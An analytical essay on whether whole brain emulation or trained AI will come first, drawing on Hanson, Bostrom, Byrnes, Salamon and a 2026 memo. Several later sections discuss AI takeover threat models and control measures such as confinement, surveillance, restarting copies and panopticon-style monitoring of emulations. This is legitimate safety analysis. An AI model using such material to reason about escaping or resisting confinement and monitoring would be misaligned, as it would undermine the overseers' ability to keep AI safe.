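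Marr's own example, addition, shows how strange such a method can be. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. It had learned to represent each number as a rotation around a circle and to combine the rotations with identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Nobody had put any trigonometry into the network. A programmer working from the top down would have written a much simpler program, and someone copying a brain would presumably have reproduced whatever method people use to add hours.

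Today's trained networks are closer to Bostrom's brute-force methods, though he was thinking of genetic algorithms. He considered both brute force and borrowing from the brain undesirable because they could succeed before their builders fully understood what they were building. The leading AI companies now work in much this way, building systems they don't fully understand.

### Birds and aeroplanes

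People who think copying the brain is unnecessary often point out that aeroplanes do not flap their wings. Marr wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers.

Aeroplanes fly without feathers or muscles, so a natural system's way of doing something need not be the only way. But the comparison gives no reason to think that another way of being intelligent is easy to find. Before 1903, people could see from birds that flight was possible, but that did not tell them how to build an aeroplane.

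The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* (2018), says people constantly put the comparison to him, and he accepts only part of it. Aeroplanes fly faster and further than anything resembling a bird could. But people still can't fly up from the ground and perch in a tall tree, or take off and land wherever they like without large, very noisy machines. Birds influenced the Wright brothers, as *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* also notes. Brooks adds that the study of flying animals still informs aircraft design, and gives the example of the winglets at the tips of modern jets' wings.

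Engineers have since made some progress on perching. In 2021 a team at Stanford gave a small four-rotor drone legs modelled on a peregrine falcon's, which let it land on branches and grip them. The team borrowed only the part of the bird that solved the problem, not its feathers or digestion. This approach is much closer to brain-inspired AI than to emulation.

For Brooks, the equivalent of perching is work that requires a machine people can understand. He imagines a robot that cares for an old man at home for ten or twenty years. It has to steady him in the bathroom and understand what he means as he starts to forget nouns. If it finds that his pyjamas are wet and he asks it not to tell his children, it has to decide whether to keep quiet. Brooks thinks a machine that had a lot in common with humans would be a better partner in such work, though he doesn't think it would have to do everything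 the way humans do.

A common objection to the comparison is that aeronautical engineers had a theory of lift, whereas nobody has a theory of intelligence. What the Wrights actually had was a formula:

L = k S V<sup>2</sup> C<sub>L</sub>

Here L is the lift, S is the area of the wing, V is the airspeed, and C<sub>L</sub> is a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The accepted value of the constant k had been about 0.005, in the units of the time, since the eighteenth century. The Wright brothers' gliders produced much less lift than the formula predicted, so they measured k again and got about 0.0033. They also built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 wing shapes to find C<sub>L</sub>. They flew in 1903 without the mathematical theory of why a wing produces lift, which Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski worked out between 1902 and 1906.

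AI developers are in a similar position. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that when data and computing power are plentiful, a language model's loss falls with its number of adjustable parameters N roughly as

L ∝ N<sup>−0.076</sup>

A model with ten times as many parameters therefore has about 16% less loss. Like the lift formula, this one came from measurement, and developers used it to decide how large a model to build without knowing why it held. The objection is therefore weaker than it looks, but it still has some force. The Wrights needed to predict lift, whereas loss is only an average error in predicting text, and developers cannot use the formula to predict how large a model must be to do someone's job.

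Flight is also a much simpler goal than intelligence. Brooks thinks the Wrights succeeded because they worked out how to control an aeroplane, after others had achieved nearly enough lift and engine power. He expected AI to need at least a hundred advances like this, and he doubted that deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) was the change in perspective that would produce them. This now looks too pessimistic for work done with text, code and mathematics. Much of the progress since then has come from larger networks, more data and further training, without a separate invention for each ability. Caring for a frail person is a harder test, and success at mathematics is weak evidence that a system could do it.

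### Hanson's argument about brains and brain cells

Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias compares the routes by what their builders have to replace. An emulation needs models that can substitute for brain cells. Ordinary AI, by which he means every other approach, needs algorithms that can substitute for almost everything useful that a whole brain does. A brain is made of brain cells, so it can't be simpler than they are, and Hanson expects the cells to be easier to replace.

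The argument depends on four premises:

1. On either route, people have to understand something well enough to build a working replacement for it.
2. The other costs of emulation, scanning and computing, depend on how complex the cell models are.
3. An adequate model of a brain cell is far simpler than the cell.
4. An adequate replacement for a whole brain is not far simpler than the brain.

Hanson recognises that the third and fourth premises are necessary. A brain can't be simpler than its cells, but the simplest good substitute for a brain could be simpler than the simplest good substitute for a cell. This would require a design for intelligence much simpler than the one evolution produced, and cells so intricate that no modeller could simplify them. Evolution would also have had to miss the simpler design, despite strong selection for brains that need fewer resources.

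Decent evidence supports the third premise. Hanson's examples were the cells that first process sights and sounds. Cochlear implants restore useful hearing without a detailed model of the ear. Quanta Magazine reports that an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single biological neuron, which is a lot for one cell but tiny compared with a language model.

However, imitating a cell's signals from moment to moment is the easier part. An emulation that learns also needs rules for how each type of cell changes over hours and days. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), the memo behind the estimate of $40,000 an hour, considers finding these rules by growing neurons in dishes for one to three months, stimulating them, preserving them and measuring their molecules. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100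 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed. According to the memo, nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron, and the human brain has somewhere between 100 and 1,000 types.

The second premise is doubtful because the effort of scanning a brain also depends on how many connections must be traced. Even if every neuron obeyed one simple equation, a human brain would still have some 170 trillion synapses. The fly model that correctly predicted most feeding and grooming responses uses about the simplest neurons possible, but tracing its wiring took people decades of combined work.

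People who train an AI don't have to work out its complexity for themselves, so the argument fails at its first premise. Hanson assumed that if an AI needs something as complicated as a brain, people have to design that complexity. Emulation and training both combine a fairly compact set of rules with an enormous amount of detail, which an emulation gets from a scan and a language model gets from text. The fair comparison is therefore between a model of brain cells and a learning rule, which fits on one line. The text was also already on the internet, whereas a scan of a human brain would cost around $100 billion.

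In a later post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson gives a different reason to bet on emulation. He describes the brain's software as a marvel of integration and abstraction. Engineers build software from separate modules, which makes it smaller and quicker to write, but it also decays faster as people keep changing it. He therefore expects that for a long time artificial software will need unrealistically large investments to match brains at what they do best. He also expects ems (his word for emulated people) to become much cheaper than human workers soon after they arrive, and to take back many tasks that people had lost to computers.

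The investments did become very large. The memo puts worldwide spending on AI research and development at $100 billion to $200 billion a year. But the resulting software is not modular in the way Hanson had in mind. A language model uses the same network for law, chemistry and poetry, and nobody built a separate part for each. Training seems to have produced some of the integration that he thought only brains had. Cheap ems also look unlikely at $40,000 an hour, at least until memory prices fall a long way.

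Hanson may still be right that brain cells can be modelled more simply than whole brains. But he made that claim to predict which route would succeed first, and the evidence so far is strongly against his prediction.

### Learning from human text

Language models imitate human writing, although their builders didn't copy a brain. The models learn from text that people wrote and produce more like it. In the roadmap's terms, this is simulation rather than emulation. A language model doesn't simulate any particular person, because it learned from millions of writers.

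Training on text also resembles distilling an emulation into a smaller network, except that the network learns from text people have already written, so nobody has to run an emulation.

Language models only partly support the claim that copying is unnecessary. They are very strong evidence that a machine can write, program and do mathematics without a copy of the brain's structure, but much weaker evidence that it could do so without copying human behaviour, because the leading general-purpose systems all began by imitating it. An advocate of emulation could reasonably say that AI developers still copied nature, using the products of human intelligence instead of its machinery.

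In a 2026 comment on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* on the website LessWrong, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes called language models "a kind of low-fidelity emulation of what people already know". In his view, AI developers have already captured what people know, but they might still learn from the brain how people figure out something new.

The AI proofs of 2026 solved open problems, whose answers were not in the training text. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only know what people know. Developers now also train models in ways that rely less on imitation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek further trained a model that had already learned from text, using trial and error. It rewarded the model for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems but gave it no human examples of how to reason. The model's score on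 a demanding American mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%.

It is unclear whether practice alone would be enough. Self-play has produced superhuman chess programs, but chess has fixed rules and an obvious winner. Most human work has neither, and nobody has trained a system to do a wide range of it without human data.

Training a network to imitate human behaviour may also give it some of the brain's inner workings. Quanta Magazine describes research by Ev Fedorenko's group at MIT, which found that different artificial networks can have activity similar to each other's and to the brain's, and that networks and brains process sentences in similar ways. The similarity is far too loose to count as emulation, but it suggests that some of the brain's methods are good ways of handling language, which training can produce without anyone copying them.

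Humans still learn from far fewer words than language models do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words in the first twelve years, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on over 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because a child also sees and touches things and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. Even so, the gap is the best reason to think the brain uses learning methods worth borrowing.

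### Borrowing from the brain

Brain-inspired AI lies between emulating the brain and designing AI without reference to biology. Byrnes argues for it in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020). AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Byrnes begins by conceding nearly everything critics say about the brain's complexity.

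One of Byrnes's examples is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reprogrammable chip in 1996. Thompson let a computer vary and select designs until one could tell two tones apart. The winning circuit had only 37 logic gates, which seems too few for the job, and it behaved differently on other chips of the same type. It apparently relied on electromagnetic effects that no engineer would have used. Evolution had far longer to produce such tricks in the brain.

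Another example is a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives rhythmic movements in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for decades and still cannot fully explain how it works, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with a single line of code.

Byrnes generalises from this that if a circuit in the brain does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, and then write their own program to do it. He argues that the useful part of what a circuit does cannot be hopelessly complicated, even if the mechanism is. In Marr's terms, he thinks researchers should study the brain until they understand the task and the broad method, and then ignore the mechanism.

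He is most confident about the neocortex, the outer sheet that makes up most of the human cerebral cortex. He regards it as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, builds a predictive model and uses it to choose rewarding actions. If some feature of the neocortex helps it do this, there should be an understandable reason. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he places our evolved instincts. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in another 499, with no tidy explanation.

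He therefore concludes that the main principles of human intelligence may be much easier to understand than the nervous system of a worm with 100 neurons. Researchers know what they want from human intelligence, such as conversation and invention, but any detail of the worm's nervous system could be an accident or an adaptation to something that happens once in five generations.

Given this argument, failing to emulate worms is weak evidence about when AI will arrive. The argument is less convincing as a forecast that AI developers would get their methods from the brain. Byrnes calls his view that we already vaguely understand the neocortex "a not-terribly-justified gut feeling". He also judges that the neocortex is uniform enough for one learning method to explain it, whereas many neuroscientists expect that understanding the brain will take centuries. Five years later, in the Future of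 Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), he was still discussing brain-inspired methods as perhaps the most plausible route to AGI.

The brain supplied some of AI's most important early ideas. Quanta Magazine traces artificial neural networks to a 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. The science historian Matthew Cobb calls their framework "complete rubbish" as a description of nervous systems, but it was a very productive mistake. The perceptron, a 1958 learning machine, drew on the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that connections grow stronger with use. Networks that recognise objects in pictures use a simplified version of the layers that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in cats' visual cortex.

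Later examples of AI borrowing from neuroscience are harder to find. Backpropagation, the method that works out how much each number in a deep network contributed to an error, was not directly based on neuroscience. According to the memo, Richard Sutton started from behavioural psychology and mathematics when he developed an algorithm for learning from reward. The algorithm matches the way dopamine neurons seem to signal the difference between expected and actual reward, but he had developed it nearly a decade before the best-known dopamine experiments in 1997. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) describes the two fields as now following "divergent paths".

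Some researchers are trying to bring neuroscience and AI back together. Srikanth Ramaswamy's laboratory at Newcastle University found in preliminary work that artificial neurons learned better as a group when they fired at different rates. His team has also proposed giving networks the kind of information that neuromodulators carry, so that they could keep learning as brains do. At the University of Illinois, Mattia Gazzola's team attaches living neurons to artificial components. Ramaswamy told Quanta Magazine that too much biological detail takes a lot of computing power, and that researchers need to find a "sweet spot". Emulation also has to balance detail against computing power, but developers of brain-inspired AI can drop any detail that does not improve the results.

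The best-funded attempt is a start-up called Flourish. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) puts its value at $2.5 billion and says Bezos, Amazon's founder, provided about a fifth of the new money. Flourish wants to build models that use much less power than language models, and says a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* reports that the company uses wiring maps and other neuroscience to design its models' architecture and does not plan to make chips. The reported $500 million is more than a decade of spending on emulation itself, which by the memo's estimate is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year.

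### How much emulation research would spill over

Bostrom expected emulation research to contribute to brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude mind. To emulate a brain, researchers have to learn how neurons respond and how synapses change. AI developers could use any findings that help a network learn, without waiting for a complete scan.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) uses this prediction to argue against the research. It says that a true human emulation would be very valuable, but that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems would be bad, because it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would already count as a partial emulation. The essay concludes that copying the brain without trying to understand it would not avoid this harm, because researchers would still have to test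 small models and use machine learning to fill gaps in their data, and both would be useful to AI developers.

The memo comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. It estimates how much sooner AGI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation research:

- Neuroscience accounts for about 3% of progress in AI.
- $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience.
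- The acceleration is therefore 0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, or about 18 hours.

The estimates range from about five hours to four days. A longer wait for AGI would not change the result, because neuroscience would have more time to contribute but the $100 million would be a smaller share of total spending.

The 3% is a judgement based on a list of major advances in deep learning. Neuroscience strongly influenced perhaps 20% of them over the whole history of the field, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost none in the past five. The other input, spending on relevant neuroscience, is also uncertain. The memo puts it at $1 billion to $2 billion a year for this calculation, but elsewhere gives $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience. With the lower figure, the acceleration would be about two days. The calculation is in an appendix, and an AI model wrote most of the appendices, according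 to a note in the memo's LessWrong version. But the arithmetic is correct, and even a tenfold error would leave the effect at about a week.

A more serious objection is that past averages may be a bad guide to a breakthrough. The essay accepts that neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far, but attributes this to neuroscience not having got very far. The memo does allow for a breakthrough. Its high estimate of four days is based on a supposed 20% chance per decade that neuroscience reveals something fundamental that brings AGI forward by five years, an average gain of one year per decade, or 10%.

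The memo and the essay could both be right, because they address different questions. The memo estimates what $100 million would do on average, and most such spending would get nowhere near an emulation. The essay considers what would happen if a project came close to succeeding. A project that worked out the brain's rules for learning might well transform AI, but a typical grant has a tiny chance of doing so. Flourish will provide some evidence. Its investors presumably hope for more than the acceleration of about four days that the memo's central estimate implies for its $500 million.

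The effect also depends on what the researchers study. Byrnes thinks mapping the wiring of a whole brain would reveal little about how the cortex learns, because thousands of smaller studies have already measured the same kinds of cells and connections. He is also not worried that AI developers could use a copy they did not understand. For example, he says the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating a chip's individual transistors. Research into the rules of plasticity would be more useful to AI developers, and emulation requires it.

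### Which route comes first

Experts disagreed about this even before the recent progress in AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014) describes a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose several. None of the respondents from the 100 most cited authors in AI chose whole-brain emulation, compared with 46% of those who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. The most cited authors have turned out to be closer to the truth, although the conference attendees had thought more about the question.

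Trained networks are now so far ahead that emulation is very unlikely to catch up. The more optimistic forecasts put the first human emulation in the late 2040s, while the memo's author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Byrnes also expects AGI first, and suggests it could then help people work out how to upload minds.

Even with AGI's help, emulation would have to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to soak into tissue. The memo's estimates are 3 to 12 months to find the rules by which neurons change, 2 to 4 months to test them on a mouse, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain. Most of these steps have to happen in sequence, so the total is 7 to 20 months if nothing goes badly wrong.

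An emulation might nevertheless arrive suddenly. A comment in the reading group compares it to picking the lock on a store of advanced technology. Better lockpicks yield nothing until the door opens, and then everything inside becomes available at once. The analogy fits a finished emulation better than the research leading to it, if Bostrom is right that partial results would help AI developers.

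Emulation could still come first if governments halted the development of more capable AI for several decades and let brain research continue. Spillover from neuroscience into AI would then matter much more than today, because neuroscience would be one of the few remaining sources of new ideas for anyone trying to get around the ban.

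## Why someone might still want a copy of a human mind

If AI can do the same work for less money, any remaining reason to want an emulation must depend on the emulation being human. For example, simulating a fear of heights would waste computing power in a system that proves theorems. But in a copy of someone's father, that fear may be part of what makes the copy him, and leaving it out to save computing power would make the copy worse.

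Someone who hopes to survive as an emulation, like Moravec's patient, wants a copy of their own memories and habits. Zanichelli and colleagues note that some clinicians want a model for testing psychiatric treatments quickly. That model would need the brain chemistry that an employer would leave out. These people lose little if AGI comes first, except for those who die waiting. Timing matters more for emulation as a safety measure, because the copy would have to exist before the most dangerous AI systems do, or soon after.

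### Human values

Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, gives the classic version of the safety argument. Values differ a great deal even between animal species, and they probably vary much more among the minds that people could design. Most such minds, if powerful, would rearrange the world in ways that would kill us. An emulation would start with the goals of the person scanned. Because people know roughly what humans are like, they could prepare many of the safeguards before the technology arrived.

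Salamon illustrated the drawback with a picture of marching soldiers. Human values have not prevented wars or tyranny, and most people who held them needed the cooperation of others. A comment on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well, and a society with a few greatly enhanced emulations would be extremely unequal. Even a perfect copy of a decent person might not stay decent in such strange circumstances. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 memo, also doubts that a human would be more trustworthy than an AI trained and tested for the purpose.

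According to the memo, researchers can also see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person. That comparison holds for living people, but the operators of an emulation could record the state of every simulated neuron. They might not understand the recordings, but nobody fully understands a language model's internal activity either.

A bigger problem is that the copy may not have human values. Researchers will probably have to fill gaps in their data by training parts of the model until it behaves well. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that each gap filled this way weakens the safety argument, because it is much easier to find a learning rule that works than to find the one humans use. The result could behave like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly become something else. On the whole, the argument from human values is good for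 a nearly perfect emulation but poor for the kind that people are likely to build first.

### Copies of trusted people

A related plan is to scan a few trusted researchers and run many fast copies of them while AI is becoming dangerous. Salamon imagines an arms race in which the leader is four years ahead, as she says the United States was with the nuclear bomb. If the leader's emulations ran a thousand times as fast as people, those four years would give them 4,000 years to design careful safety measures.

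The memo's estimate of speed is much lower. Its emulation updates every neuron in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so running at N times human speed leaves

time per step = 100/N microseconds

With 20,000 GPUs, each one handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, each step of the emulation lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for exchanging signals. At ten times, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short for the update alone. Using more GPUs per emulation would shorten the update but raise the price, and it would not speed up communication much. At a hundred times human speed, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a single round trip across the network.

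This may be slightly too strict. Many signals take around a millisecond to pass between neurons, so the processors might not need to exchange them at every step. But at a thousand times human speed, that delay would shrink to a microsecond. By the memo's figures, a four-year lead would give each copy about 20 years of thinking. That would still be valuable if nothing else could do the research, but the copies would probably arrive after AGI and cost far more to run.

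Emulations would also have to keep the judgement that made people trust the originals. According to the memo, the brain's moment-to-moment signalling tolerates a lot of damage, since people who have lost large amounts of tissue can still talk and think, but the rules for how neurons change over hours and days are more delicate. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) impair the formation of memories, and lost sleep interferes with consolidating them. By analogy, an emulation that got these rules slightly wrong might resemble the original after years on a drug, still recognisable but with a different personality and way of learning. In the memo's worst case, uploading would produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

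The drug examples don't quite support the distinction. Benzodiazepines strengthen the inhibitory currents between neurons, which are part of the fast signalling that is supposed to be robust. Missing a hemisphere is also very different from having a small error repeated in every neuron. Both points make the objection stronger, because they suggest that errors in the fast signalling could alter character too.

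Operators might limit errors by running each copy only briefly. They would start it from a saved state, give it a small part of a problem, and restart it before errors built up. Other copies would combine the results. In one idealised version, which AI safety researchers call HCH, a person answers a question with help from copies of that person, who can consult further copies.

In the comments on the essay, its author and a reader discussed how long each copy would have to last for such a team to prevent an AI catastrophe within five years. The author was sceptical of copies that lasted two minutes or half an hour, found five to ten hours "plausible-ish", and thought a month would probably be enough. The reader thought copies that lasted six months would have a better than 20% chance of success. Both admitted they were guessing. According to the memo, a copy without long-term plasticity would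 probably behave plausibly only for seconds or minutes. The easiest copies to make are therefore probably too short-lived for this work, and useful ones would need at least some of the plasticity that researchers don't know how to model.

### A copy to study or improve

Researchers might want a single copy as a working example of human values. They could put it in thousands of moral dilemmas, change one detail at a time, and trace how it reached each decision. One copy needs far less hardware than a workforce of copies, so the cost matters less.

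The memo's objection is that other sources would supply most of the same information more easily. Language models have learned a great deal about human moral reasoning from text, and researchers can interview living people, whereas scanning a person's brain would destroy it. One person's values may not represent anyone else's, so researchers might have to scan many people. A copy would be most useful for finding out what people would conclude after years of reflection. But that would be especially hard to emulate, because errors would accumulate over the years and nobody could check the result against the original person.

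Steven Byrnes wants a wiring map of the human brain, a more limited goal than a running copy. In the comments on the same essay, he argues that the core of human kindness lies in what he calls the Steering Subsystem, several thousand small groups of neurons that control innate drives. Specialists carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so studying them all would take hundreds of years. Byrnes thinks a map would show specialists which groups to study first, and he hopes for a basic human one by about 2040 or 2050. A map looks like a better investment than a running copy for learning where compassion comes from, because it would be useful long before anyone could emulate the whole brain. The essay's author doubts it would help much with alignment and worries that publishing it would help people build partial emulations.

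The most ambitious proposal is to improve a faithful copy until it becomes superintelligent. The essay describes a true human emulation as "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI" that might increase its own intelligence and then stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. The author accepts that an emulated person would be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity, but thinks the existing danger from AI would justify the risk.

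The memo replies that if a small change in brain chemistry can alter someone's personality, a change large enough to produce superintelligence could alter it far more. Salamon also worried that an edited brain could quickly become inhuman. She compared the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that changing one part affects many others. Engineers could compare each improved version with a saved original and discard any that had changed for the worse. This would catch crude failures, but the original could not easily judge the reasoning of a mind much cleverer than itself. People face the same difficulty with any superintelligent AI.

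### If governments halted AI development

All these plans do better if governments stop the development of more powerful AI and keep it stopped. There would then be time to develop the copies, and they would not have to compete with better AI. The memo accepts this as its one favourable case and calculates how much spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would help.

Suppose the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, so that it survives for t months with probability e<sup>−ht</sup>. Building an emulation takes T months, and the early spending brings it forward by Δ months. The spending makes a difference only if the halt collapses during the time saved, which has a probability of about

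e<sup>−hT</sup>(1 − e<sup>−hΔ</sup>) ≈ hΔe<sup>−hT</sup>

A very stable halt makes the saving unnecessary, and a very unstable one collapses before the copies are ready either way. The benefit peaks at h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The memo takes T as 12 months and Δ as 0.3 months, which gives 0.9%. It lowers this to 0.3%, because the halt is unlikely to be exactly the ideal length. It then multiplies by a 1% chance that such a halt happens and emulations turn out to be useful, and by a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of existential catastrophe if they arrive in time:

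0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup>

So $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million.

The result depends heavily on when the halt begins. Twelve months is realistic only if AI at or near human level does most of the research, and in that case work done today would save little time because the AI would redo most of it. If governments imposed the halt sooner, emulation would take decades and today's work would keep its value. For example, bringing a 30-year project forward by three years would give a peak benefit of 3/(2.718 × 30), or about 3.7%, four times the memo's best case. The calculation also measures only the value of getting emulations slightly sooner. They could be very useful during a long halt even if spending $100 million today did little to hasten them.

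One commenter on the essay defends emulation on these grounds, calling it the safest thing to fund once AGI research is banned. The commenter argues that emulation gives results sooner than enhancing human intelligence through biology, because researchers don't have to wait years for children to grow up. It is also easier to test than AI alignment, because ordinary scientists can check whether an emulated mouse behaves like a mouse. The commenter also expects that even if a greatly scaled-up chimpanzee emulation became superintelligent, it would probably be better aligned than a scaled-up language model.

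The point about testing is good, though tests on mice would provide little evidence about whether a human copy's character would stay the same for months. The claim about chimpanzees is much weaker, since wild chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups. The essay's author replied that someone else could enlarge the emulated mouse cortex and train it into a powerful AI that was not aligned at all, so permitting the research would undermine the ban.

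A bolder proposal is to fund a crash programme now instead of waiting for a ban. David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, presented such a plan at a workshop of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. He thought it might produce human uploads before 2040 if funding were unlimited. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue in which Sandberg took part, discussed barcoding neurons as a possible obstacle. The date is not absurd if money is unlimited, but emulation receives only tens of millions of dollars a year.

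### An economy of copies

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most complete attempt to describe a world in which emulations succeed. Hanson assumes that they arrive within about a century and before any other kind of human-level AI. He also assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that engineers can make only small changes to emulations because nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it.

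The rest follows mostly from ordinary economics. Employers copy the most productive workers, so the great majority of ems descend from fewer than a thousand people. Copies of the same person form clans, whose members trust and support one another. As in Hanson's 1994 essay, unlimited copying drives down wages, which in this scenario fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, lives in virtual reality and spends most of its waking life at work. Some copies, which Hanson calls spurs, exist for a few hours to do one task and then end or retire to a much slower speed. The economy doubles about every month. Humans can no longer compete for jobs, and live on their investments if they have any. After a year or two of calendar time, something else replaces this arrangement.

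Rival AI removes the most important assumption, that ems are the cheapest workers who can do everything humans do. An em can support itself only if its wage w covers the cost of running it, c<sub>em</sub>. If an AI can do the same job for c<sub>AI</sub>, employers will not pay more than that, so the em needs

c<sub>em</sub> ≤ w ≤ c<sub>AI</sub>

Hanson's world has no c<sub>AI</sub>, so wages fall only as far as c<sub>em</sub>. With AI able to do the work for a small fraction of an em's cost, the condition is far from met. Customers who insisted on a human could hire a living one for much less than an em. Any ems who existed would depend on savings, charity or an owner, and there would be no reason to make billions of them.

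The thousandfold speeds in Hanson's *The Age of Em* don't depend on what AI can do, but they look unlikely given the memo's hardware estimates. Other parts of the book apply to AI itself. Developers can copy a trained AI agent, save its state and end it after one task, and competition between copies should push the price of its work towards the cost of running it. Humans might still have to live on investments. The book may therefore be a better guide to an economy of AI agents than to one of copied people, though AI agents might not share the human desires and loyalties that Hanson uses to predict how ems would behave.

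Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, while computers are slower, because its effects would be more gradual. More tentatively, they suggest scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, which would increase the number of emulations at the start. Much of the danger depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, and open research makes it safer still. But if computing time is easy to steal, emulation could upset the balance of power between countries, and open research might increase the danger.

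Eckersley and Sandberg preferred a gradual start, and present hardware fits that preference. If the world has 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, as forecast in the memo, they could run only about 5,000 emulations in total. A thief would need more than 20,000 GPUs to run a single copy, and that many would be hard to hide. But emulation will probably come after AGI, when computing power is likely to be far more plentiful, which would bring back the sudden arrival that Eckersley and Sandberg wanted to avoid.

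### Suffering in animal and partial copies

Long before anyone emulates a human brain, researchers will have emulated many animals, with many failures. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes that people assume an emulated system might have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. An experimenter who would need a good reason to hurt a real mouse would also need one to run the same experiment on an emulated mouse. The emulated mouse would in some ways be easier to treat well, since researchers could give it perfect painkillers with no side effects.

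People can accept the principle without believing that software can suffer. In his blog post *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition* (2015), Sandberg argues from uncertainty. Nobody understands consciousness, and researchers have an incentive to decide that a simulation feels nothing, because this spares them work and conflict. Once they have decided this, it is painful to change their minds. He thinks they should look for more evidence and avoid doing things they might later regret.

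A model's size is a poor guide to how much care it deserves. Sandberg worries about CyberChild, a simulated infant with only 21 neurons in each brain region, because its many regions formed a fairly complex network. He thinks it is in some sense more meaningful as an organism than Spaun, a much larger model designed to solve problems. By the same reasoning, a human-sized model with random local wiring may deserve less concern than a good emulation of a mouse.

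British law is one possible standard. According to *The Interests of Digital Minds*, every project in Britain that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods (such as octopuses) needs a licence. If the same rule covered emulations, it would apply to those of mice and zebrafish but not to those of the flies and worms that researchers will copy first. That seems a reasonable place to start, but the licence would also have to cover failed versions, and a badly fitted model might be in a state that no real animal has ever experienced.

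Failed human copies would be much worse. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, and that researchers would have a duty to care for them. If it would be wrong to switch off life support for a person in the same condition, it would be wrong to switch off the copy. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, he foresees large numbers of emulation "patients" using up resources with no realistic prospect of a cure. Researchers could pause them until a cure existed, unlike living patients, but it is unclear whether the copies would have a right to be run from time to time. The scan also destroys the original brain, so volunteers would in effect be agreeing to assisted suicide with an unknown chance that the emulation would work.

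Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine how this could go wrong during a halt to AI development. In their story, governments ban systems above a certain level after a series of disasters in the 2030s, and by 2080 a company called OpenMind is pursuing emulation instead. It builds Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She is incoherent at first, and after trial and error equivalent to several million years of brain activity, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic. After another million years or so, she can think clearly and the safety tests begin.

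Bradley and Saad don't predict that a typical emulation would be treated this way. They claim that the usual methods for making an AI safe, such as confinement, surveillance and changing its goals, could easily wrong a being with interests of its own. They describe ten challenges, which involve wrongs like deceiving such a being, destroying it or making it suffer. They argue for delaying such systems until people have resolved these problems, though they do not think ethical alignment is impossible.

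This creates a serious difficulty for the safety argument. Salamon suggested that operators could test and retest an emulated person, restart them from a saved state, and confine each copy to a carefully designed role. She compared this to the panopticon, a prison in which a guard can watch every inmate, and acknowledged that moral objections might prevent it. Such control would make copies much safer, but it would be wrong because they are human, which is also why people wanted copies in the first place. Treating them as free colleagues would be far better morally, but would leave less protection if a copy's values had changed.

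### Removing traits from a copied person

An employer who ran copies of human minds would have a reason to remove boredom, hunger and the wish to go home. Salamon mentions an essay by Bostrom about a competitive world in which people can engineer job skills without the traits that usually accompany them. Owners who kept those traits would pay for computing that their rivals didn't need.

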